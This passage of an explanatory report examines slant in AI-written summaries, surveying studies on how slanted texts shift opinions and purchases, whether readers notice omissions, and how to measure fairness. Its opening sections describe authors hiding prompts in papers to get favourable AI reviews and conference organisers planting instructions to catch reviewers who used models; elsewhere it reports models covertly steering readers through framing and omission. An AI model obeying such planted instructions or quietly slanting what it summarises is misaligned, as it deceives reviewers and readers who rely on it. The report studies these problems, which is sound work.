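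Human reviewing is unreliable too. An experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by different reviewers. Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors vary from one reviewer to the next and partly cancel out, while models tend to make the same errors. An author who has learned what a popular model likes can therefore use that knowledge every time, whereas knowing what one human reviewer likes helps little with the next submission.

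### Misconduct, or a test of careless reviewers?

ICML considers it scientific misconduct to submit a paper with a hidden prompt intended to get a favourable AI review. Its 2025 rules already prohibited reviewers from using models to write reviews, but ICML does not accept that ban as an excuse. It compares this to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. ICML did not reject the papers it found with hidden prompts, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. It reported them to its oversight committee and board.

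Some authors say they were testing reviewers. A professor at Waseda University in Japan, who co-wrote one of the preprints, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Such text does not affect a reviewer who reads the paper without AI, but a request for praise is a poor test because the author benefits when a reviewer fails it, and nobody can distinguish the resulting review from a sincerely favourable one. A genuine test would ask for something harmless and easy to recognise in the review.

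ICML ran a test of that kind in 2026. It assigned each reviewer to a policy that either banned AI or allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submission for models to include two phrases in their reviews, chosen at random for each paper from a list of 170,000.

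*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. ICML rejected all 497 of their papers, about 2% of submissions, to penalise the reviewers for breaking their agreement. It was not judging the papers' quality or accusing their authors of planting anything.

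The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review. They are less confident that they caught everyone. The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of AI. The method also became public early in the review period, and a reviewer could avoid detection by rewording the model's text.

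The ICML test is also the clearest evidence that a planted instruction can change real reviews, since it affected what hundreds of reviewers submitted. But the instructions called only for harmless, unremarkable phrases, and reviewers might be more likely to notice unearned praise.

NeurIPS used hidden prompts for the same purpose in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. Auer objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects, while Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it. The NeurIPS organisers have told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but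 a reviewer who blames the authors and never asks the organisers could still do so.

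## Do slanted summaries change what readers think and do?

A planted instruction or a badly worded prompt changes a text, but readers might ignore the text's tone or know enough about the subject to correct for it. To test whether such changes affect readers, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the same material and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from what they read.

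### Opinions after reading about history

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front, who wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour.

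Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and the rest read one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they used survey data to give the model political opinions to write from. All the AI versions were factually accurate, according to Shu and colleagues, so any slant had to come from omission, emphasis or framing. For example, a writer could present the Seattle strike as workers acting together or as a shutdown of the city.

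After each account, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged the scores over the two events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (*d*) | Chance of a more liberal answer than a Wikipedia reader's |
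|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | 50% |
| AI, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 | 54% |
| AI, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 | 58% |
| AI, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | 46% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the results were similar for each event on its own. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The last column converts *d* into the chance that a randomly chosen reader of that version gave a more liberal answer than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If the text had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

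### What a tenth of a point means

On this scale, 3 means moderate and 4 means somewhat liberal, so the default version moved the average by a tenth of one step. That average could have come from every reader moving slightly, or from one in ten moving a full step while the others didn't move.

Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance to one leaning towards somewhat liberal. This makes the change sound larger than it is, because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5, the midpoint between the two labels. An equal change from 3.37 to 3.47 would not have crossed that midpoint.

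A shift this small could matter in a close vote, though it hardly matters for one reader. If opinion on a ballot question were evenly divided and varied about as much as it did in this study, moving everyone by 0.1 would switch about five voters in every hundred to the other side, and moving everyone by 0.2 would switch roughly twice as many. These estimates assume that every voter reads the summary and that the effect lasts until polling day, and neither is likely.

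### Why Wikipedia is not a neutral zero

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and its articles on strikes and protests may themselves be slanted. In the experiment, GPT-4o's default version left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia did, but this doesn't show that the default version was more liberal than a fair account would have been. If Wikipedia's text leaned slightly conservative, the AI version could have been the fairer one.

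The study also had no control group that read nothing, so the Wikipedia readers' 3.47 may be what Americans already thought about strikes and curricula, or all four versions may have pushed readers in the same direction by different amounts.

GPT-4o's writing probably differs from Wikipedia's in style as well as slant, so some of the effect could come from style. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids this problem because the same model wrote both. Their readers' average opinions differ by 0.31 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This is the study's best evidence that an accurate account can influence opinion through slant alone, but the researchers asked for that slant. The evidence on default slant still depends on the comparison with Wikipedia.

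The two events do not seem to be a special case. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended by default to frame similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, in a liberal way, even without the instruction to write as a historian and teacher. However, they tested readers' opinions only for the original two events.

### Which readers changed their minds?

The liberal version moved liberals (0.21 points), moderates (0.18) and conservatives (0.19) by about the same amount. The conservative version moved conservatives 0.17 points in the conservative direction but had no significant effect on moderates or liberals.

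Liberals apparently resisted an account that contradicted their politics, as one might expect, but conservatives did not. The scale can't explain this difference, because it left liberals plenty of room to move in a conservative direction. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write as a conservative may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own leaning and produced a less persuasive text. If so, the asymmetry comes from how one model writes rather than from a difference between liberal and conservative readers.

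The default version shifted opinion in the whole sample, but had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Shu and colleagues report that a further statistical test gave moderate support for there being no effect in each group. If the overall effect is real, however, some readers' opinions must have shifted.

The most likely explanation is that the groups were too small. If participants had divided evenly between four versions and three ideologies, each combination would have had about 160 people, and a difference would have needed to reach roughly 0.16 points to be statistically significant, so an effect of 0.1 in every group would have gone undetected. By the same rough calculation, 0.1 is barely significant in the whole sample, so a replication could easily fail to find it. The effect of the liberal version is about twice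 as large and much less likely to be due to chance.

### Summaries on a search page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, some had one that emphasised harms, and the control pages had no summary. The table gives the effect sizes compared with the control group.

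| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Each kind of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so people who read about benefits ended up about half a standard deviation from people who read about harms. This gap is somewhat larger than the one between readers of the liberal and conservative histories. Like those histories, the summaries were designed to take a side, so the result doesn't show how far an ordinary search summary moves people.

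Xu and colleagues directly compared the strength of warning and reassuring summaries and found no significant difference for any of the three outcomes. The data therefore don't establish that warnings affect what people intend to do while reassurance affects only what they think, although the table seems to show this. An effect of 0.21 can be statistically significant and an effect of 0.09 not, even when the difference between them isn't significant.

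Summaries of benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and among people who trusted AI more. Neither factor significantly changed the effect of summaries of harms on attitudes. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement made no difference to their effect on intentions or support for policies.

### Would you buy this headlamp?

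A slanted summary might influence purchases more than political views, because most people already have some opinion about strikes, while a shopper comparing two unfamiliar headlamps may know only what they read on the page.

Alessa and colleagues tested whether changes in sentiment affect people's decisions after a peer reviewer objected that they had measured only the changes themselves. They recruited 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They told the reviewer that participants chose the product about 84% of the time after reading a summary and about 52% of the time after reading an original review. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

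The abstract of the final paper by Alessa and colleagues says people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, and UC San Diego repeated the phrase. The gap is 32 percentage points, as ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives more exact figures of 83.7% with a summary and 52.3% without, which means summary readers were 60% more likely to choose the product. The "32%" figure therefore understates the effect in this experiment, though it greatly overstates what the experiment shows about AI summaries in general.

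According to UC San Diego, the researchers chose summaries with "extreme framing changes", such as from negative to positive, rather than a random sample. Changes to positive are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, Alessa and colleagues reported figures for four models that put these changes at about 4% of review summaries in total. If the other 96% had no effect on buyers, AI summaries would raise purchases by little more than one percentage point on average. They could also lower purchases, since the most common change those four models made was from positive to neutral, which might put some buyers off.

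Many changes in sentiment would also not affect a decision. One customer praised a Samsung tablet's apps and customisation, complained about its storage, connection and battery, and returned it. GPT-3.5's summary kept the praise, the complaints and the return. The labelling model classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative, so this counted as a change. Yet a shopper would probably draw the same conclusion from either text. Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how large a change must be to affect behaviour.

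It isn't entirely clear what participants were choosing between. ScienceBlog describes a choice between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If that is right, 52% is close to chance, and 84% means that participants usually chose a product with a glowing summary over a rival with a less favourable text, not that 84% wanted the product at all. This would explain why half of the participants seemed willing to buy things with lukewarm or bad reviews.

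The percentages are shares of choices, not of people. The published test statistic implies roughly 700 choices, or about ten per participant. The test treats these choices as independent, but one person's choices tend to be similar, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Even if each participant had made only one choice, with 35 people in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

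A more serious gap in the design is that no group read summaries that kept the original tone. The summaries were shorter than the original reviews, and people may be more willing to buy when they have less to read. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the 32 points came from the change in sentiment, though brevity seems unlikely to explain most of it.

Alessa told UC San Diego that the impact could be much more extreme when more is at stake. It could also be smaller, because someone choosing a medical treatment has a stronger reason to check the original than someone imagining buying a radio. Clinicians rated cancer treatments more highly after reading abstracts with spin, so expertise doesn't fully protect readers. But they too were rating treatments in an experiment.

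### What people remember

Reading a summary of an event could change what a witness remembers. Research on this has mainly tested the effects of false details, which a faithfulness check could catch, rather than the effects of emphasis.

Police increasingly use AI to write incident reports. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report of it. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same team concludes that errors in these reports can distort people's memory of an incident and their view of it.

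A written summary may be a fairly weak way to plant a false memory. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment that compared misleading summaries with misleading chatbots. People who read a misleading summary recalled slightly more false details than people in the honest and control groups, but the difference could have been due to chance. Misleading chatbots had the strongest effect. Perhaps people absorb a false detail more readily when they have to respond to it than when they only read it.

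Sim, Eiger and Kohno also found omissions in the first part of their September 2026 memory study, where 19 of 20 summaries left out the collision in a video. Their memory experiment mostly concerns errors. Participants watched a video, read an accurate or misleading summary and, after a delay, took a recognition test. To test slant, researchers would need to give witnesses a summary with no false statements and measure whether reading it makes them less likely to remember what it left out.

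### Time, repetition and newer models

Shu and colleagues asked readers for their opinions right after each account. The shift in opinion might fade within days as readers forget the text. Or they might forget the text but keep the impression, which would be worse because they could no longer trace their opinion to a source they might have reason to doubt.

How repeated exposure affects readers is an equally open question. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, calls the effects "modest" but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. Later summaries must eventually have less effect, because if every summary moved a reader by 0.1 points, about 15 would take the average participant from 3.47 to the most liberal answer possible. The total could be anything from barely more than 0.1 points to a substantial change.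 Readers might get used to a model's tone and discount it, but they may not realise that the summaries influence them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way.

Outside an experiment, people choose what to read. They may skim a summary, open its sources, ask a follow-up question or see the opposite slant elsewhere. All of these would probably weaken the effect of any one summary. But someone who always asks the same assistant will see the same slant each time, often on subjects they know little about.

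GPT-4o and the models that Alessa and colleagues tested are now old. A newer model's default account of the Seattle strike might lean less, or lean the other way, so the 0.1-point shift is weak evidence about current products. The findings on deliberately slanted text should stay relevant longer, because they depend on how people respond to what they read, not on which model wrote it. If newer models write more persuasively, though, the effects could be larger today.

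## Do readers notice the slant?

A slanted summary should do less harm if readers notice the slant, because they can then discount it or check the sources. Researchers have studied three kinds of awareness, and a reader can have one without the others. Someone who reads the favourable summary of the ten supplement trials might sense that it is upbeat, and even realise that it has made them keener to buy the supplement, without knowing that it leaves out the six trials that found no effect.

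### Emotional language and missing views

Readers seem to react more readily to loaded language than to missing views. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, tested both by having chatbots rewrite a news article about local disaster planning and FEMA, the US emergency management agency. The prompts asked for either neutral or emotionally extreme language, and for either a balanced article with at least two perspectives or a one-sided article that left out opposing views. Forty-five people read each of the four resulting versions, and another 45 read the original. Participants rated their article before learning that a chatbot had rewritten it.

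| Version | Seemed biased (1–7) | Arguments favoured one side (1–7) | Disgust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.33 | 2.62 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 3.07 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.42 | 2.80 |
| Extreme, balanced | 5.36 | 5.53 | 3.36 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.38 | 3.36 |

On average, extreme language raised the bias rating by 0.35 points, while leaving out opposing views raised it by 0.01. Readers rated the balanced article in extreme language as the most biased. Even when asked whether the arguments favoured one side, they gave the one-sided and balanced versions the same average score, 5.40. Tone had a clearer effect on emotions, since both versions in extreme language provoked significantly more disgust than the original.

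The effect of tone on perceived bias is less certain. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no two versions differed significantly, though the difference between the two balanced versions came close. Khatiwada and colleagues connect that difference to the hostile media effect, in which partisans see balanced coverage as biased against them. This explanation is plausible because a balanced article in extreme language presents every partisan with an angry statement of the opposing view, but they did not test it by comparing participants by party.

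Readers may have overlooked the missing views partly because few were missing. Software that scored the mix of viewpoints gave the one-sided versions 1.30 and 1.22 and the balanced ones 1.40 and 1.37, out of a maximum of about 1.58. Some participants may also have paid little attention. On average, they rated the same articles as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy, much as people would if they chose 5 for everything. The researchers also discarded 115 of the 225 written responses, including copied text, AI-written answers and hotel reviews.

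Three political scientists who checked the rewrites saw the changes clearly. Khatiwada and colleagues attribute this to the experts' training, but re-reading the original before judging each version may also have helped. In a rewrite of a different article, about a bombing and a travel ban, the chatbot left out that the bomber was Egyptian. The ban did not cover Egypt, so omitting this detail makes the ban look like a more logical response to the attack than it was. A reader who saw only the rewrite would have no reason to ask about the bomber's nationality.

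Comparing a rewrite with the original may not be enough for readers to notice the slant. At the end of the experiment, the ordinary participants who had read a rewrite saw the original and rated how much the chatbot had distorted it. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the one-sided and balanced versions.

A summary can also mislead by looking too balanced. If 90 commenters oppose a plan and ten support it, "some welcomed the plan while others had concerns" is true and sounds fair, but it hides how lopsided the split was. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) showed 144 people simulated online discussions, some with AI summaries. Summaries that described the discussion in words made polarised threads seem balanced, and participants changed their opinions less as a result. A reader who expects slant to look one-sided would have no reason to suspect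 such a summary.

Govers and colleagues also tested summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. These summaries shifted participants' views towards the majority's more than the comments alone did. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the majority knows. The percentages are useful to readers who want to know what commenters think, but may mislead those who treat popularity as evidence that the plan is good.

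### Do people know what influenced them?

*First Impressions* compared what changed people's minds with what they said had helped them decide. In the study, 278 US adults looked at four products from Amazon (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags) and said whether they would buy each one for a friend. Participants first rated each product from the seller's description. They rated it again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other.

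The reviews were real, and either all favourable or all unfavourable. To get matching summaries, the researchers took Amazon's AI summary and reversed its judgements by hand, keeping the topics and sentence structure. The camera's autofocus was "fast and better than the A7Riii" in one version and "slow and not better than the A7Riii" in the other. Each participant saw all four combinations of favourable and unfavourable summaries and reviews, each for a different product.

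On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the summary on a five-point scale. The table breaks down this shift, with estimates from the study's published statistical model for someone whose earlier rating was average.

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Unfavourable | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Unfavourable summaries had a much larger effect than favourable ones, as the researchers had predicted from earlier work on customer reviews. Part of the difference could come from the rating scale's upper limit. A seller's description is meant to make a product look good, so many participants probably started with high ratings that a favourable summary could hardly raise.

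According to the abstract, whichever source people read first anchored their judgement. In the detailed results, however, summaries had far more effect when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. Someone who reads a slanted summary and then the reviews can therefore still change their mind. Xu and colleagues also found that summaries had more effect at the top of the page, but they did not test whether reading the other search results undid that effect.

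When the summary and reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, which moved attitudes about 0.7 points further than the summary did. The researchers had predicted the opposite. When the two agreed, there was no significant difference. The first result counts against the idea that people simply defer to AI, and some participants wrote that they trusted other people more. But four full reviews contain more detail than a one-paragraph summary. In one of the camera reviews, a photographer described refunding a client after the shutter jammed, and a story like that might persuade people regardless of who wrote it.

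Amazon and Google put the AI summary first, and many readers will stop there without seeing the text that could correct it.

After each product, participants ranked the description, summary and reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the reviews first by a wide margin, and placed the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases. Yet the summary had moved them more than the reviews in about 27% to 28% of cases. In about a third of cases, the ranking didn't match the source that had moved them more, and most of these participants had credited the reviews when the summary had the larger effect. (The paper's percentages do not quite fit together, perhaps because some of them leave out ties.)

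The researchers call this "unrecognized reliance", but the ranking tests it only indirectly, because helpfulness is different from influence. Suppose a summary and four reviews all criticise the dog leash. A participant who sees the summary first will lower their rating then, and the reviews will confirm it. The whole change counts as the summary's effect, although the participant could reasonably call the reviews more helpful because they explained what was wrong. Nobody asked participants directly which text had changed their mind.

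*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) studied people using an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. Among participants who held the opposing view, 30% noticed that the assistant was skewed, but more than half agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only about 20% thought it had influenced them.

People who already agreed with the assistant were more likely to say that it had affected their argument, although it presumably had less to change. They may have meant that it gave them new points to support their view. If so, people can overlook a text's pressure on their views even when they recognise its help.

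### Labels and warnings

Labeling a text as AI-written is a common form of disclosure, but it doesn't tell readers whether the text is slanted. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a label affects what people learn. The study used the same two historical events and four versions as the opinion study by Shu and colleagues, and the two papers probably report the same experiment. The researchers told half of the participants whether AI or people had written the accounts, then asked everyone factual questions.

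Readers of GPT-4o's default version answered more questions correctly than Wikipedia readers, with an effect size of 0.48. The label made no significant difference to the scores of people who read AI text. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also outscored the Wikipedia readers, so people still learned more facts from accounts written to take a side. The AI texts had shorter sentences and scored better on standard readability measures, which Karell and colleagues suggest may be the reason.

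A label might still affect how much people trust a text. Khatiwada and colleagues write in their abstract that disclosing the chatbot's involvement modestly improved trust, but in their results trust fell by about 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. That fall was barely statistically significant, and in another analysis they found no reliable effect of disclosure. Participants also saw the original article before giving their second rating, so any loss of trust could have come from comparing the two texts.

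A warning about bias gives readers more information than a label about authorship, but it didn't help in the largest test. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some were given AI suggestions that favoured it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the opinions of those given suggestions moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

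In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions. Most participants who received biased suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

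Warnings might work better for summaries than for writing suggestions. Reading a summary is more like reading a static list of arguments than getting suggestions while writing, and the same arguments had less effect as a list. Someone who has just written an argument may adjust their opinion to fit it, or infer from their own words what they must believe. A reader hasn't committed to anything and may find it easier to discount the text. But neither would know from a general warning about bias how large a correction to make.

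*First Impressions* suggests another limit of warnings. Its participants already considered the AI summaries less helpful than the reviews, but the summaries still influenced them, so a warning designed to make people more sceptical of AI would repeat what they already believed. The researchers propose showing people how their stated preference compares with the source that actually influenced them. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning may need to appear next to the biased text while people are using it, but neither team has tested its idea.

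### Why a missing point is hard to notice

Readers can see extreme language in the summary itself, but they can detect an omission only by comparing the summary with something else, such as the sources, another summary or their own knowledge. This would explain why readers in the experiment by Khatiwada and colleagues noticed the tone of the extreme versions but barely responded to the missing views.

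Readers can even feel better informed when the summary and reviews they see slant the same way. In *First Impressions*, when the summary and reviews conflicted, 80.6% of answers indicated that participants thought they had all the information they needed. The figure rose to 89.3% when the two agreed, although these participants had seen only praise or only criticism after the seller's description. Disagreement between the sources alerted some people that information was missing.

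Some participants who had seen only favourable reviews asked for unfavourable ones, and others asked how the star ratings were distributed. Online shoppers know that almost every product has some bad reviews, so they can notice when there are none. Readers of a short account of the Seattle General Strike have no similar expectation of what it should contain.

Polished writing may also make readers less likely to look for gaps, because they can take fluency as a sign that the writer knows the subject. The evidence is indirect. Karell and colleagues found that people learned more facts from the AI texts, which were easier to read, and a reader who has learned a lot has little reason to feel misled. But the factual questions covered only points that appeared in every version, so a reader could answer them all correctly without knowing what their version had left out. Researchers would need to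 present the same slanted content in smooth and clumsy prose to isolate the effect of polish, and see whether people trusted the clumsy version less.

People's ratings of a summary are also a poor guide to its balance. Xu and colleagues found that participants considered search summaries emphasising health harms more useful than those emphasising benefits, although both kinds were one-sided by design. That preference may be sensible, since missing a danger can do more harm than missing a benefit. But a company that judged its summaries by such ratings could end up favouring alarming ones.

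Finally, readers often need the knowledge they wanted from a summary to recognise what it omits. One participant in *First Impressions* wrote that, knowing little about cameras, they felt underinformed even though the summary and reviews looked very positive. That doubt is sensible, but a reader who has it still doesn't know what to look for. Lahlou and colleagues could spot the gaps in Claude's mainstream review of food systems because they had already read some of the research it overlooked.

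## What would a fair summary contain, and how is a departure from it measured?

Lahlou and colleagues found gaps in Claude's mainstream review of food systems by comparing it with their own idea of what the review should have contained. Anyone who calls a summary slanted makes a similar comparison, usually without stating the standard. Two people with different standards can therefore agree on every fact about a summary and still disagree about whether it is fair.

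An expert's summary is an imperfect standard because experts leave things out too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinicians' consultation notes against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of the omissions were probably good judgement, since a short note can't include everything. Still, a model scored against these notes could lose marks for including something the clinician forgot.

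A rule for fair summaries is easier to check and dispute if it is stated. Good arguments support each of four rules: covering views in proportion to their presence in the source set, giving each side equal space, weighting views by the quality of their evidence, and fitting the summary to the reader's purpose.

### The case for each standard

A proportional summary gives each side the same share of space that it has in the sources. If 180 of 200 buyers like a kettle and 20 report leaks, a tenth of the summary should be about leaks. Anyone can check this by counting, and it leaves the writer little room to favour one side.

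Under an equal-space standard, each side gets the same space, however many sources it has. This suits a reader who must choose between arguments, because the number of people who make an argument is weak evidence of whether it is right. A council considering a car ban should hear the traders' main objection in full, even if only three traders wrote in. *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) applies both this standard and the proportional one to groups of people posting on social media, and calls them equal representation and proportional representation.

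On a question of fact, the reader mostly wants to know what is true, so the best evidence should get the most weight. The ten supplement trials in the earlier example were alike in size and quality. Suppose instead that the one trial that found harm had 5,000 participants and the other nine had 50 each. A summary that gave all ten equal weight would badly mislead the reader.

The last standard is whether the summary suits the reader's purpose. A pregnant woman who asks whether the supplement is safe needs to know about the trial that found harm and how carefully researchers looked for it in the other nine. She has little use for a balanced account of whether the supplement works. A summary can fail such a request by including accurate but irrelevant material. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) tested whether models keep to a perspective that the user specifies. On simple questions, the models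 included most of what belonged in the answer but also a lot that didn't, even when they had exactly the right documents. The paper therefore recommends scoring inclusion and exclusion separately.

Readers don't consistently apply any one of these rules. Shandilya and colleagues asked six people to judge summaries of tweets about the 2016 US election and the MeToo movement. Their judgements sometimes followed the balance between political or gender groups, and sometimes how well the summary represented the various opinions. Six people is a very small sample, but people probably do mean different things by "fair".

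### False balance and other conflicts

Suppose 58 sound studies find no link between a vaccine and an illness, and two small, poorly controlled studies find one. A summary that gave both findings equal space would probably lead readers to conclude that scientists are divided, a problem known as false balance. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on viewpoints in text, argues that diversity is valuable when it reflects the real range of informed opinion, but becomes a problem when fringe or harmful positions are treated as just another viewpoint.

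A proportional summary would give the two studies about 3% of its space. That may be too little for a worried parent who has heard about them and needs a paragraph on what is wrong with them. A summary can discuss a weak case at length without slant if it makes the weakness clear. False balance comes from presenting the two cases as equally strong.

A summary can match the proportions of its sources perfectly and still misrepresent the evidence. This can happen when sources repeat one another, as rewrites of one press release do, or when the source set is skewed, as with the search tool that reached most of the studies favouring car bans but fewer than half of those against.

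Weighting studies by quality can correct for both, but a writer who wants a particular conclusion can grade unwelcome studies as weak. Honest graders also disagree. In a similar task, Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of clinical details, and the models agreed barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.18). Kappa was 0.66 in a test with a written grading guide, but that test also used a different pair of models and different details.

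A summary's purpose is the easiest standard of fairness to abuse, because a writer can choose what to leave out and then invent a purpose that justifies it. The standard works only if the reader states the purpose beforehand, or at least sees it.

These conflicts are easier to settle by starting with the reader's purpose, since it determines which question the summary has to answer. If that is a question of fact, sources should be weighted by quality, or by proportion if nobody can grade them. Equal space is most defensible when the dispute is about values and each side has a serious argument.

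### Coverage, gaps and distance

Once someone has chosen a standard, they can measure how far a summary departs from it. The simplest measure is the coverage rate, the share of one side's points that appear in the summary. If a side has *n* points in the source set and *s* of them appear in the summary, its coverage rate is

*c* = *s* / *n*

The gap between two sides, A and B, is the difference between their rates:

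gap = *c*(A) − *c*(B)

A third measure compares the whole mix of points. Let *p* be a side's share of the points in the source set and *q* its share of the points in the summary. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all sides:

*D* = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

*D* is the fraction of the summary's points that would have to change sides to match the source set, so a distance of 0 means the two mixes are identical. The sum is halved because it counts each of those points twice, once as an excess on one side and once as a shortage on another.

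In the supplement example, benefit, no effect and harm make up 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 of the source set. Suppose that a summary cites all three trials that found a benefit, one that found no effect and not the one that found harm. The coverage rates are 3/3, 1/6 and 0/1, or 100%, 17% and 0%. The summary's mix is 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the distance is

½ (0.45 + 0.35 + 0.10) = 0.45

The table applies the same measures to other summaries of the ten trials, including the three written out near the start of the report. The gap is the difference between benefit and harm, in percentage points.

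| Summary | Benefit covered | No effect covered | Harm covered | Gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benefits, one null result, no harm | 100% | 17% | 0% | 100 | 0.45 |
| One trial of each kind | 33% | 17% | 100% | −67 | 0.27 |
| The favourable summary | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.60 |
| The unfavourable summary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| The plain version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

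No single column is enough to detect slant. The favourable summary covers benefit and harm fully, so it has no gap between them, but it has the largest distance because it omits the six trials that found no effect. An auditor who compared only benefit and harm would pass it. The unfavourable summary gets a perfect score on everything despite its slant.

Mentioning each side once also does little to ensure that a summary is fair, as the second row shows. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports the same problem with product reviews that models invented. Checking whether each topic came up at least once gave little indication of whether the topics came up as often as they did in people's reviews.

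A short summary can't always reach a distance of zero. If it has room for only four of the ten trials, the lowest possible distance is 0.15, and two selections achieve it. One has three null results and a benefit, and the other has two null results, a benefit and the harm. Although the formula rates them equally, most people thinking of taking the supplement would want the one that mentions the harm.

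The formulas work for other standards if the auditor changes the target or the weights. An auditor could weight each trial by its number of participants. If the trial that found harm had 5,000 participants and the others had 50 each, the first-row summary's distance would then rise from 0.45 to 0.92. The auditor would set *p* to one third for each outcome to give them equal space. The target also depends on which source set the auditor uses. A summary that matched the 56 car-ban studies the search tool reached would have a distance of 0 from those studies and 0.17 from all 100.

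Distance, like the score for changed sentiment, doesn't show which way a summary leans, so a model that leans each way equally often can have the same average as one that always favours critics. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by averaging the signed differences over many summaries, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. By this measure, most of the 13 models tested gave too much weight to negative Amazon reviews, left-leaning tweets and right-leaning news articles. Those models are now old, but the opposite results for tweets and news suggest that testing one kind of text isn't enough to call a model "left-wing" or "right-wing".

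### Two tests for human judges

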